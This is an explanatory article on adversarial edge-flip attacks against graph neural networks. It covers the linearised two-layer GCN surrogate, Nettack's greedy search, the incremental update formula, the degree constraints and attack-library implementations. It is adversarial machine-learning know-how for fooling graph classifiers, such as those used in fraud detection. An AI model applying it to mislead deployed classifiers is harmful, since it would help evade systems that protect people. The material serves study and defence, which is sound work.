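# Linearised two-layer graph convolutional networks as surrogates for attacking graph neural networks

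## Node classification on graphs and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as people linked by friendships, bank accounts by payments, or papers by citations. Its prediction about an item depends on both the item's own description and the items linked to it. This usually improves the prediction, but it also means that an attacker can change the prediction by adding or removing a few links, without changing the item's description.

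Most attackers would not be able to see inside the model they want to mislead, the victim model. They can instead train a simpler surrogate model on the same data, find link changes that fool it, and hope that the same changes fool the victim. The usual surrogate is a two-layer graph convolutional network with its nonlinearity removed, which *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced for this purpose. Whether the same changes are likely to fool the victim depends on how graph neural networks classify nodes and on what the attacker knows and may change.

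### Sorting papers by subject

Much of this literature uses Cora as a test set. Cora is a collection of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links between them, and each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. The papers are the nodes of a graph and the citations are its edges. Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of the other papers when only a few are known. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested on 1,000 others.

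The adjacency matrix A holds the edges. It has a row and a column for every paper, and the entry A_uv is 1 if there is a citation between papers u and v and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored who cited whom, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for each of 1,433 words, and a nonzero entry means that the paper contains the word. Training uses the labels of 140 papers. The unlabelled papers are also in the graph during training, with their words and citations but without their classes. This is called a transductive setting, and it matters for the timing of attacks.

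### Averaging over neighbours

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling does two things in each layer. It replaces every node's row of numbers with a weighted average over that node and its neighbours, and it multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. The averaging weights come from the propagation matrix Â:

Â_uv = (A + I)_uv / √(d_u d_v)

Here I is the identity matrix, which gives every node a self-loop, and d_u is the number of u's neighbours, counting u itself.

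Suppose a paper p has two neighbours, q and r, so its degree is 3. Neighbour q has no other links and a degree of 2, while r has eight links and a degree of 9. The new row for p is then 0.33 times its own old row, plus 0.41 times q's, plus 0.19 times r's. Neighbour r gets a smaller weight than q because it has more links. The weights add up to 0.93 rather than 1, so calling the result an "average" is slightly loose. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, note that the rule differs from a plain mean by a minor normalisation constant.

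The two-layer version, which most of the attack literature uses, is

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

The innermost product, ÂX, mixes each paper's words with those of its neighbours. W₁ compresses the 1,433 mixed word values into 16 hidden values, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The second Â mixes the hidden values across neighbours again, W₂ turns them into seven class scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The entry Z_vc is the probability that paper v belongs to class c. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −ln Z_vc over the labelled papers, where c is the known class of v. Because Â is applied twice, the prediction for a paper depends on everything up to two links away.

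The averaging improves accuracy a lot. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for a network that used the words but not the citations. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5%. The gap was narrower on Pubmed, where the GCN reached 79.0% and the other network 71.4%.

Averaging over neighbours works in a citation graph because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. Graphs with this property are homophilous, and averaging in them strengthens whatever the members of a class have in common. In a heterophilous graph, edges often join different classes, and the same averaging can make the classes harder to tell apart. The GCN formula doesn't require neighbours to share a class, but *Dagger* (2026), a paper on copying graph neural networks through queries, describes standard networks of this family as implicitly relying on homophily.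 Most attack results come from homophilous graphs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as its homophilous graphs and adds Squirrel and Chameleon as heterophilous ones.

### What the attacker may do

If an image classifier's weights are fixed, an attacker can change its prediction for a picture only by altering that picture. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, point out that in a GCN an attacker can change a node's prediction without altering the node's own features or edges, because changes to its neighbours also affect it. It wasn't obvious in advance that this would make graph models fragile, and Zügner and colleagues also considered the possibility that a prediction that depends on many nodes would be harder to change than one that depends on a single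 node.

An attacker's basic move is to flip an edge, which means adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one. In an undirected graph, this changes two mirrored entries of A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Edge flips are a bit artificial in a citation network, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit. An attacker might also edit features or insert fake nodes, but edge flips are the main concern here.

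A budget Δ caps the number of changes. For edges alone the condition is

Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ

where A′ is the changed adjacency matrix. When Zügner and colleagues tested whether their attacks carried over to other models, they set Δ to the target's degree plus two. This is generous. Going by the count alone, an attacker could delete every citation a paper has and add two false ones. Ngo and colleagues also report results for a budget of one.

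A changed graph can look odd even when the attack stays within its budget, so Zügner and colleagues added a condition on its degrees. In many real networks the degrees roughly follow a power law, with many nodes having few links and a few having very many. They fitted a power law to the clean graph's degrees and another to the changed graph's, and allowed a flip only if a likelihood-ratio test showed almost no difference between the two. The threshold was so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. But the test covers only degrees, so a false citation between a paper on genetic algorithms and one on probability theory can pass it easily.

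Attacks also differ in whose edges change. A direct attack changes the target node's own edges, while an influencer attack changes only the edges of other nodes. For example, to change the predicted class of paper p, an attacker might give its neighbour q a false citation to an off-topic paper. The two-layer GCN then mixes the off-topic paper's words into q's representation, and q's representation into p's. Both kinds of attack are targeted, meaning that they aim at particular nodes. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

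Attacks also differ in when the graph is changed. In evasion, the attacker changes the graph after the victim has trained on the clean version, and the victim's weights stay fixed. In poisoning, the victim trains on the changed graph. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the realistic case for transductive node classification, since the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph. It is also harder for the attacker, because retraining can adjust the weights to the false edges.

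Researchers measure an attack's success by the classification margin, which is a node's score for its true class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the victim misclassifies the node. For example, if the victim gives a paper a probability of 0.6 for its true class and 0.3 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.3. If false citations change those probabilities to 0.35 and 0.45, the margin falls to −0.1. Some researchers calculate the margin from log-probabilities instead, which changes its size but not its sign.

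### What the attacker knows

Jin and colleagues sort attackers into three groups. A white-box attacker has everything, including the victim model's weights. A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training labels, so they can train their own model. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but has the graph and features and can query the victim for its outputs.

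Papers do not use these labels consistently. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) contrasts attackers who have full knowledge of the model with outsiders who have only its predictions, which leaves no obvious place for an attacker who has the data but no predictions. *Blackknife* (2026), which concerns graphs with several types of node, applies "strict black-box" to an attacker who never queries the victim and trains a local surrogate from the links visible around the target. It is safer to define an attacker by what they have. Here, a gray-box attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim's architecture, weights or outputs.

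### The attacker's problem

For a poisoning attack on one node v of class y, Zügner and colleagues write the problem as follows. Among all graphs (A′, X′) that respect the budget and the other constraints, find the one that maximises

max_{c≠y} ln Z*_vc − ln Z*_vy

where Z* is the victim's output on the changed graph, computed with the weights θ* that minimise the training loss on that same changed graph.

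The expression is the margin, in log-probabilities, with its sign reversed. The problem is difficult because θ* depends on the graph the attacker picks, so the victim must be trained on that graph before the attacker's score can be computed. This makes it a bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. For evasion, the inner problem has to be solved only once, on the clean graph.

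A gray-box attacker can't carry out the inner step. They don't know the victim model's architecture, so they can't train a copy of the model, and they can't observe its predictions.

Knowing the victim would not be enough either, because the search is discrete. An edge is present or absent, so the attacker can't approach a solution in small steps, as attackers do with the brightness of pixels. There are also many graphs to try. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of papers, each of them a possible flip. Kipf and Welling reported a training time of four seconds on Cora. At that rate, retraining the GCN once for each of the 2,707 flips that involve a given paper would take about three hours, and retraining it once for every possible flip in the graph would take 170 days. With five flips, even a direct attack on one paper has around 10¹⁵ combinations.

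The attacker therefore replaces the victim with a model they can train themselves and evaluate quickly. Zügner and colleagues trained their simplified GCN on the clean data, searched for the flips that most damaged its prediction for the target, and then trained the real victims on the resulting graph. Every success against those victims is a case of transfer, in which changes found on one model worked on another.

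How surprising a transfer is depends on how much the victim resembles the stand-in. Besides the ordinary GCN described above, which differs from it only by the ReLU and the second weight matrix, these are the undefended victims that come up later:

- Column Network (CLN), from Pham, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Column Networks for Collective Classification*, gives every node its own small network, whose layers combine the node's previous values with the mean of its neighbours' values through separate weight matrices.
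- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaces the fixed entries of Â with learned weights, so that how much a neighbour counts depends on the features of both nodes.
- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton and colleagues, samples a fixed number of neighbours, aggregates their values and places the result alongside the node's own values instead of blending the two.
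- GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds up the neighbours' values without dividing by degree and passes the sum through a small multi-layer network.
- DeepWalk, from Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, takes random walks along the edges, treats them like sentences to learn a vector for each node without using X or any labels, and leaves the classification to a simple method such as logistic regression.

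## The two-layer GCN without its nonlinearity

Zügner and colleagues needed a model simple enough to search quickly but that still averaged over neighbours as a GCN does. They replaced the ReLU in the two-layer GCN with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

### Two steps from the GCN to the surrogate

The full network is

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

With the identity in place of ReLU, everything inside the softmax is a plain product of matrices:

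Z′ = softmax( Â Â X W₁ W₂ )

The grouping of a matrix product doesn't matter, so the first two factors combine into Â². The last two are both learned, and nothing now stands between them, so a single learned matrix W can replace W₁W₂:

Z′ = softmax( Â²XW )

On Cora, W₁ is 1,433 × 16 and W₂ is 16 × 7, so their product W is 1,433 × 7, with one weight for each pair of a word and a class. This reduces the number of weights from 23,040 to 10,031. This second step loses no expressive power, because 16 hidden values are enough to write any 1,433 × 7 matrix as a product W₁W₂, so all of the loss comes from removing the ReLU.

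The attacker can drop the softmax too. It exponentiates a node's scores and divides them by their total, so the logarithm of each probability is the score minus a number that is the same for every class. That number cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. If S = Â²XW is the matrix of scores, the surrogate loss for a target v of class y is therefore

max_{c≠y} S_vc − S_vy

This is the reversed margin from the attacker's problem, computed on the surrogate. The attacker looks for the edge flips that maximise it.

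### Training is logistic regression

Training changes W but not Â or X, so the attacker can compute Â²X once, before training starts. Each row of Â²X holds a paper's words after two rounds of averaging. Take the paper p from the earlier example, whose neighbour q has no other links and whose neighbour r has eight, and suppose that r's seven other neighbours have three links each. In p's row, p's own words get a weight of 0.31, q's get 0.34, r's get 0.09, and those of the seven more distant papers get 0.03 each. The words of q get slightly more weight than p's own. They can reach p by moving there in the first round and staying, or by staying at q in the first round and moving in the second.

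The remaining step is to fit softmax(X̄W), where X̄ = Â²X. This is ordinary multi-class logistic regression with the averaged words as inputs, and its cross-entropy loss is convex in W. This means that for any two settings of the weights, the loss halfway between them is no higher than the average of their two losses. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, which is not guaranteed for the GCN.

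Although the surrogate's loss is convex, it probably has no minimum. The standard Cora split has about ten times as many words as labelled papers. If the labelled papers' rows of averaged words are linearly independent, some W classifies all of those papers correctly, and scaling up that W brings the loss ever closer to zero without reaching it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the loss a single minimum. The attacker can also stop training early, as Zügner and colleagues did. They had labels for 20% of the nodes, trained the surrogate on half of them, and stopped when the error on the other half began to rise. A surrogate trained this way depends somewhat on its starting weights and on when training stopped, even though the loss is convex.

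Released attack code builds the surrogate in the same way, with a few details that the formula omits. The original code (Zügner, 2018) builds on an existing GCN implementation. The example in *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, a guide to the DeepRobust attack library, also starts from an ordinary GCN, the library's own, with 16 hidden values. It switches off the ReLU, the bias terms and dropout (the random zeroing of values during training). It then fits the model on the training labels, using a validation set and early stopping with a "patience" of 30. Nettack, the 2018 attack on single nodes, and Metattack, the 2019 attack on accuracy across the whole graph, both use this same surrogate.

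DeepRobust's surrogate thus keeps W₁ and W₂ separate during training, which makes the loss non-convex. Reversing the sign of every weight in both matrices leaves their product, and so the loss, unchanged. But halfway between the two settings, all weights are zero and the model gives every class the same probability. The set of possible classifiers is the same as with a single W, though training can take a different path through it.

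GreatX, another attack library, accepts a surrogate that the user has already trained and multiplies its weight matrices into one W. If it finds bias terms, it ignores them and warns that the model may not be a perfect choice. A bias in the last layer shifts the class scores by fixed amounts, and a bias in the hidden layer adds a term that passes through Â and so depends on the edges. Ignoring either one gives the attack different margins from the trained model's. A ReLU is easier to miss because it has no parameters, so the loop that multiplies the matrices can't detect it. If a user passed in an ordinary trained GCN, the code would still produce a W, but from weights that were trained with a ReLU between them.

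### What is linear, and in what

The scores S = Â²XW are linear in W if the graph and the words stay fixed, which is why the training problem is so simple. They are also linear in X if the graph and the weights stay fixed. Adding word i to paper u changes the gap between class c and the true class y at target v by

[Â²]_vu (W_ic − W_iy)

whatever other words the papers contain. Suppose a word's weight is 0.5 higher for class c than for p's true class. Adding it to q raises the gap by 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17, and adding it to r raises it by only about 0.04. Zügner and colleagues used this to rank changes to words, since one calculation per word and paper gives the exact effect. The surrogate loss itself is only piecewise linear in X, because a different wrong class can become the runner-up as the words change.

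The scores are not linear in the adjacency matrix A, for two reasons. The first is that Â is squared. Suppose a paper t is more than two links from p, and a paper m is linked to neither of them. Adding only a citation between p and m, or only one between m and t, brings none of t's words to p, but adding both brings them with weight Â_pm Â_mt. Two flips together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and in other cases a smaller one.

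The second reason is that the averaging weights depend on the nodes' degrees. If p gains a third citation, its degree with the self-loop rises from 3 to 4. In a single round of averaging, q's weight then falls from 1/√6, or 0.41, to 1/√8, or 0.35, even though the link between p and q is unchanged. For this reason, even a one-layer version, softmax(ÂXW), would not be linear in A.

So the model is linear in the words and weights, while the attacker mostly changes edges. Removing the nonlinearity still helps with edges, because XW stays constant during the search and only Â² changes. Zügner and colleagues stressed in their 2018 conference slides that this lets them calculate the exact impact of a change, whereas a gradient only extrapolates it.

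### What the ReLU contributed

In the full GCN, each hidden value at a node starts as a weighted sum of the words after one round of averaging. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, so a hidden unit is on at some nodes and off at others. If every sum were positive at every node, the GCN would give the same outputs as the surrogate with W = W₁W₂.

This switching allows words to interact. For example, a hidden unit might have a weight of 1 on "neural" and −1 on "theorem". If a paper's averaged value for "theorem" is 0.3, raising "neural" has no effect until it exceeds 0.3, because the sum is still negative. Above that, the unit is on and further increases count in full. In the surrogate, a given increase in "neural" always adds the same amount, whatever the value of "theorem".

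The position of the ReLU also matters because it comes between the two rounds of averaging. Suppose a paper has two equally weighted neighbours, and the same hidden unit has the value 2 at one and −2 at the other. These values cancel in the surrogate, but the GCN's ReLU changes the −2 to zero before the second round, so the 2 still contributes to the average. As a result, the surrogate always gives the same scores to two papers with the same row in Â²X, while a GCN may give them different scores.

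Removing the nonlinearity does not change how the model uses the graph. Both versions combine word features from the same papers, up to two links away, and give less weight to neighbours with many links. An edge flip changes the same entries of Â in both, but the resulting change in the combined features can affect the class scores differently.

### The same formula as a classifier

Removing the ReLU lowers accuracy only slightly on the standard citation networks, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). They suspected that most of the GCN's benefit came from local averaging, and they proposed the linear version as a classifier, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), rather than as a surrogate. SGC can average any number of times, K, which gives softmax(Â^K XW). The 2018 surrogate is the case K = 2.

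The two models have the same formula but serve different purposes. Zügner and colleagues built theirs as a surrogate to attack, so its own accuracy is secondary. Wu and colleagues wanted SGC to be accurate and tuned its weight decay separately for each dataset. Their own runs gave the following test accuracies, in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
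|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 81.0 ± 0.0 | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 78.9 ± 0.0 |
| GCN | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.4 |
| GAT | 83.3 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| GIN | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 0.9 | 77.0 ± 1.2 |

SGC was within half a point of the GCN on Cora and Pubmed and a point ahead on Citeseer, a lead that Wu and colleagues attribute to less overfitting because SGC has fewer weights. On Cora, SGC was about 26 points ahead of Kipf and Welling's network which ignores citations, so averaging alone seems to account for nearly all of a GCN's gain from the graph. SGC's results varied very little between runs, as expected for a convex problem with weight decay, where every run converges towards the same minimum.

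The pattern held on some larger problems. On a graph of 233,000 Reddit posts, SGC scored 94.9% on F1, which combines precision and recall. The ordinary GCN ran out of memory, but two sampling-based relatives of it scored 93.0% and 93.7%. The best model in the comparison, an attention network called GaAN, scored 96.4%. On five text-classification datasets, SGC scored within 0.6 points of a GCN and trained up to about 84 times faster.

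Wu and colleagues also found tasks on which SGC did badly. In classifying whole graphs, it reached 71.0% on the NCI1 dataset and 76.2% on COLLAB, far behind GIN. But a GCN did about as well as SGC there, so the missing ReLU is probably not the cause. A likelier explanation is that GIN adds up neighbours' values without dividing by degree. On QM8, a quantum-chemistry dataset, SGC's average error was 0.03, against 0.01 for two more elaborate networks. Wu and colleagues gave no GCN result alongside those figures, so the gap could come from the linearity, the averaging rule or both.

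These results date from 2019, and the three citation networks are all homophilous. The results are good evidence that the ReLU adds little accuracy on the graphs where researchers most often test attacks, but much weaker evidence about heterophilous graphs.

### Averaging as a filter

Wu and colleagues explained why such a simple model works by treating the averaging as a filter. A single word's values across all the papers form a pattern on the citation graph. Part of this pattern changes slowly along citations, perhaps because the word is common in one research area and rare in another. Another part jumps between neighbouring papers, for instance because one author prefers a synonym. By analogy with sound, the slow part consists of low frequencies and the jumpy part of high ones. Averaging over neighbours preserves the low frequencies and weakens much of the rest, so it acts roughly as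 a low-pass filter. In a homophilous graph, the classes also change slowly along the edges, so the filter tends to keep the part of the pattern that is useful for classification.

Any column of X is a sum of eigenvectors of I − Â, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ serves as its frequency. Multiplying by Â scales each eigenvector by 1 − λ, so two rounds of averaging scale it by (1 − λ)². An eigenvector with λ = 0 is unchanged, one with λ = 0.5 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one with λ = 1 disappears.

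Without the self-loops in Â, two rounds can fail to smooth the features. One example is a graph of two papers that cite each other, with a word that appears only in the first. Without self-loops, each paper's new value is the other's old value, so the word moves to the second paper after one round and returns to the first after two. With self-loops, both papers have the value ½ after one round and keep it. In terms of frequencies, the difference between the two papers has λ = 2 without self-loops, so two rounds multiply it by (1 − 2)² = 1. Self-loops lower λ to 1, which makes the factor 0.

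On Cora, self-loops reduce the largest λ from 2 to about 1.5, so the fastest patterns keep (1 − 1.5)², or a quarter, of their size. A fairly slow pattern with λ = 0.5 keeps the same fraction, which is why Wu and colleagues call the filter "low-pass-type".

The filter is the same for every word, and training can't adjust it. In a heterophilous graph, some of the useful information may lie in the differences that averaging removes. An ordinary GCN also multiplies by the same Â twice, so it shares much of this weakness. But its ReLU acts between the two multiplications, before all of the differences are gone, so the network may be able to use some of them.

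### Copies made by model stealing

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar predictions. On Cora, SGC misclassified 19.0% of the test papers and the GCN 18.6%. If the two models misclassified none of the same papers, they would disagree on more than a third of the test set. Their errors surely overlap, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

Research on model stealing, or model extraction, measures this agreement directly, as fidelity. In that research, "surrogate" means a different kind of model, a copy that an attacker trains on a victim's answers to queries. In *Dagger*, the attacker may query at most 5% of the nodes in the victim's training graph, receives only the predicted class for each, and has no other information about the victim. *Dagger* defines accuracy as the share of new nodes on which the copy predicts the true class, and fidelity as the share on which it predicts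 the same class as the victim, even when the victim is wrong.

In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of making such copies on ten graphs. On Computers, a graph of products that people buy together, average fidelity at the smallest of five query budgets ranged from 36% to 73% across methods. They concluded that stealing is easy at medium budgets, though it was harder on heterophilous graphs. Fidelity fell when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, but this did not prevent the theft.

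The attacker trains the linearised surrogate on the known labels of the training nodes, without querying the victim, so it contains no information about the victim beyond what follows from their shared data. A faithful copy of the victim should reproduce its unusual weaknesses and its misclassifications of particular papers, but the linearised surrogate can match these only by coincidence. A gray-box attacker cannot make such a copy because they never see the victim's outputs.

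An attacker can use either kind of surrogate to attack the victim. *Dagger* lists this among the uses of a stolen copy. The attacker first makes the copy, then looks for changes that fool it and may also fool the original. Someone with query access could fit softmax(Â²XW) to the victim's outputs. The formula would be the same as in the 2018 attack, but W would reflect the victim's behaviour as well as the public labels.

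## How one edge changes the surrogate's prediction

After training the surrogate, the attacker keeps W fixed and searches for edge flips that mislead it. During this search, C = XW is a constant table with a row for every node and a column for every class. Each row holds the class scores that a node's own words would give it without any averaging. The surrogate's score for target v and class c is a weighted sum of one column of this table:

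S_vc = Σ_u [Â²]_vu C_uc

Adding or removing an edge changes only the weights [Â²]_vu, so the attacker needs to know how it changes row v of Â².

### Paths of at most two steps

Multiplying Â by itself gives

[Â²]_uv = Σ_k Â_uk Â_kv = 1/√(d_u d_v) · Σ_k ã_uk ã_kv / d_k

where ã_uk is an entry of A + I, the adjacency matrix with self-loops. The term for an intermediary k is nonzero only if one step leads from u to k and another from k to v. Because of the self-loops, a step may also stay where it is. Each nonzero term is therefore a path of at most two steps. If u and v share an edge, the paths are to stay at u and then move, to move and then stay at v, or to pass through a common neighbour. If they don't, only the paths through common neighbours remain.

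A path from u to v has more weight when its intermediary has few links. Each step multiplies the path's weight by 1/√d for the node at each end. The intermediary k is at the end of one step and the start of the next, so it contributes 1/d_k, while u and v contribute 1/√d each. In the earlier example, the seven papers that p reaches through r each had a weight of 0.03 in p's row, because r has a degree of 9. If the path to one of them ran through an intermediary of degree 3 instead, its weight would be 0.10.

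### Comparing scores without the softmax

The attacker judges a flip by the surrogate loss, max_{c≠y} S_vc − S_vy, which needs no softmax because differences in log-probabilities equal differences in scores. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, note that working with raw scores preserves both the predicted class and the ranking of changes. The predicted class is always preserved. The ranking is preserved if the attacker measures margins in log-probabilities, but with three or more classes it can differ from a ranking by plain probabilities. For example, suppose one flip puts a wrong class 1.0 ahead of the true class, with every other class far behind. The probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If another flip puts a wrong class 1.1 ahead but a third class ties with the true one, the probabilities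 are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, so the gap is only 0.40 despite the larger difference in scores.

### One flip worked out in full

Suppose a graph has six nodes in two separate triangles, one made of t, a and b and the other of x, y and w. There are two classes, and t is the target. Let s_v be node v's score in C for t's true class minus its score for the other class, and suppose this difference is +1 for t, a and b and −1 for x, y and w. The classification margin of t is Σ_v [Â²]_tv s_v.

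Every node has two neighbours and a self-loop, so every degree is 3. The weight of each node in t's triangle is ⅓ × (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓, and nothing from the other triangle reaches t. The margin is 1.000.

Now the attacker adds an edge between t and x. This raises the degrees of t and x to 4 and leaves the others at 3. The new weights in t's row are:

- t: 1/√16 × (¼ + ⅓ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.2917, for staying at t and for going to a, b or x and back
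- a: 1/√12 × (¼ + ⅓ + ⅓) = 0.2646, and the same for b
- x: 1/√16 × (¼ + ¼) = 0.1250
- y: 1/√12 × ¼ = 0.0722, through x only, and the same for w

The margin becomes

0.2917 + 2 × 0.2646 − 0.1250 − 2 × 0.0722 = 0.552

The flip lowers the margin by 0.448. The total weight of t's own triangle falls from 1 to 0.821, which accounts for 0.179 of the drop, and the opposing scores account for the other 0.269. More than half of that 0.269 comes from y and w, which have no edge to t.

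Deleting the edge between t and a would lower the margin much less, to 0.924. The weights would be 0.417 for t, 0.340 for b and 0.167 for a, which would still be connected to t through b. No opposing score reaches t, so the margin falls only because the weights in a GCN don't always add up to 1, as they would in a true average.

An influencer attack, which cannot change t's own edges, is also weaker here. Adding an edge between a and x lets x's score reach t through a, but the scores of y and w still do not reach t, and the margin falls only to 0.804.

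The prediction for a target with many neighbours is harder to change. If t belonged to a group of ten nodes, all connected to one another, the same false edge to x would leave its margin at 0.825. Zügner and colleagues chose a budget of the target's degree plus two because they had observed that high-degree nodes were harder to attack.

### Updating Â² after a flip

Recomputing Â² for every possible flip would be wasteful, since most of it stays the same. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula, Theorem 5.1 of their paper, that gives any new entry from the old one. Let m and n be the two ends of the flipped edge, and let a prime mark values after the flip. Here a_uv is an entry of A, without self-loops, and ã_uv is an entry of A + I. Then

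[Â′²]_uv = 1/√(d′_u d′_v) × ( √(d_u d_v) [Â²]_uv
 − ã_uv/d_u − a_uv/d_v + ã′_uv/d′_u + a′_uv/d′_v
 − a_um a_mv/d_m + a′_um a′_mv/d′_m
 − a_un a_nv/d_n + a′_un a′_nv/d′_n )

The first term in the brackets multiplies the old entry by the square root of the product of its two end nodes' degrees. This removes the normalisation by those degrees and leaves the sum over intermediate nodes. The factor in front of the brackets then normalises by the end nodes' new degrees.

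The second line subtracts the old contributions and adds the new ones for paths that use the edge between u and v and stay in place for the other step. One term of each pair uses ã and the other uses a, so that when u and v are the same node, the path that stays in place twice counts only once.

The last two lines do the same for paths through m and through n. Paths through other intermediate nodes need no adjustment, because the flip changes only the edge between m and n and the degrees of those two nodes.

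In the two-triangle example, m is t and n is x. For the entry between t and a, the old sum is √(3 × 3) × ⅓ = 1. The second line subtracts ⅓ + ⅓ and adds ¼ + ⅓, and the other lines are zero. The new sum is 0.917, and dividing it by √12 gives 0.265, as before. The entry between t and y was zero. Its only new contribution is ¼, from the path through x, and dividing that by √12 gives 0.072.

The formula is exact and takes the same few operations however large the graph is. For each candidate flip, the attack library GreatX applies it only to the flipped edge's two ends, their neighbours, and nodes within two steps of the target, because all other entries in the target's row are zero before and after the flip.

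### Nettack's search

Even with fast scoring, finding the best set of flips remains intractable because there are so many combinations. Zügner and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which makes the best single change, then the best next one, and so on. Their algorithm, Nettack, works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep W fixed from then on.
2. List the flips that the attacker may make. In a direct attack, these are all pairs that include the target. In an influencer attack, they are pairs that include one of the chosen influencers.
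3. Remove any flip that would change the graph's degree distribution too much.
4. For each remaining flip, compute the target's new row of Â², multiply it by C, and record the surrogate loss.
5. If the attacker may also change words, score every permitted word change.
6. Make the one change that gives the highest loss.
7. Repeat from step 2 on the changed graph until the budget Δ runs out.

Nettack never retrains the surrogate during the search, so it solves an evasion problem on the surrogate even if the attacker intends to poison the victim. Zügner and colleagues chose not to retrain because a fixed surrogate makes the problem easier.

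The table below shows a direct attack on the two triangles, without the degree test because six nodes are too few for it. At each step, the last two columns give the best flip of the other kind, which is a deletion when Nettack adds an edge and an addition when it deletes one.

| Step | Greedy choice | Margin of t | Best flip of the other kind | Margin of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add t–x | 0.552 | delete t–a | 0.924 |
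| 2 | add t–y | 0.279 | delete t–a | 0.329 |
| 3 | delete t–a | 0.038 | add t–w | 0.095 |
| 4 | delete t–b | −0.370 | add t–w | −0.137 |

In the clean graph t has two neighbours, so four flips equal its degree plus two, and the surrogate misclassifies t only after the fourth. Deletions are nearly useless at the start, when every node t can reach supports its true class. They become the better choice once t has two false neighbours, because each remaining true neighbour then contributes much of the margin.

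The running time grows as

O(Δ · |𝒜| · (N · h + D))

where 𝒜 is the set of nodes whose edges and words the attacker may change, N is the number of nodes, h is the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D is the number of words. In each of Δ rounds, every node in 𝒜 has up to N possible flips, each of which may change h entries, and D possible word changes, each of which takes constant time. On Cora, a direct attack with five flips scores about 13,500 candidates, compared with the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations of five. When Zügner and colleagues timed Nettack, its running time rose linearly with the number of flips and the number of influencers.

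Implementations differ in choices that the formula leaves open. Zügner and colleagues picked five influencers at random from the target's neighbourhood, while GreatX picks the five neighbours whose removal would lower the target's margin most. By default, GreatX also forbids deletions that would leave a node with no edges. It overwrites its list of candidates after each filtering step, so a flip that fails the degree test once can't return, whereas the published algorithm rebuilds the list in every round.

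### Which nodes make good false neighbours

The factors 1/d_k and 1/√d suggest that Nettack should favour false neighbours with few links. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) drew this conclusion from the sum over paths and also predicted that Nettack would create common neighbours between the target and other nodes. They then compared clean graphs with successfully attacked ones on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. As predicted, the target's neighbours had a lower average degree after the attacks and more edges to one another.

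Both patterns are only tendencies. Suppose the attacker in the two-triangle example could link t to an otherwise isolated node with s = −1. The margin would fall only to 0.618, compared with 0.552 for x, even though x has more links. The isolated node's own score counts for more, but it brings no neighbours with negative scores, and it returns more of t's own score to t. Common neighbours don't always help either. After adding t–x, linking t to a third triangle like x's would lower the margin to 0.261, compared with 0.279 for linking t to y.

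The fall in neighbour degree is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nodes with many links are more likely to be someone's neighbour, so a typical neighbour has more links than a typical node. Random false edges would therefore tend to lower the average neighbour degree too, but Zhu and colleagues compared the attacked graphs only with clean ones.

### The limits on changes

The degree test works on nodes with at least a minimum number of links, d_min. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent of the power law from the degrees d_i of these n nodes:

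α ≈ 1 + n / Σ_i ln( d_i / (d_min − ½) )

They compute a log-likelihood l₀ for the clean graph's degrees, l′ for the changed graph's, and l₊ for the two sets together with a single shared exponent. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 (l₀ + l′ − l₊)

A Λ near zero means that one power law fits both sets of degrees about as well as two separate ones. Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. It always compares against the clean graph, so many small shifts can't add up to a large one. A flip changes only two degrees, so the attacker can update n and the sum of log-degrees in constant time.

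The log-likelihood printed in the paper adds its last term, (α + 1) Σ ln d_i, but the log-likelihood of a power law subtracts it, so anyone who reimplements the test should check this sign.

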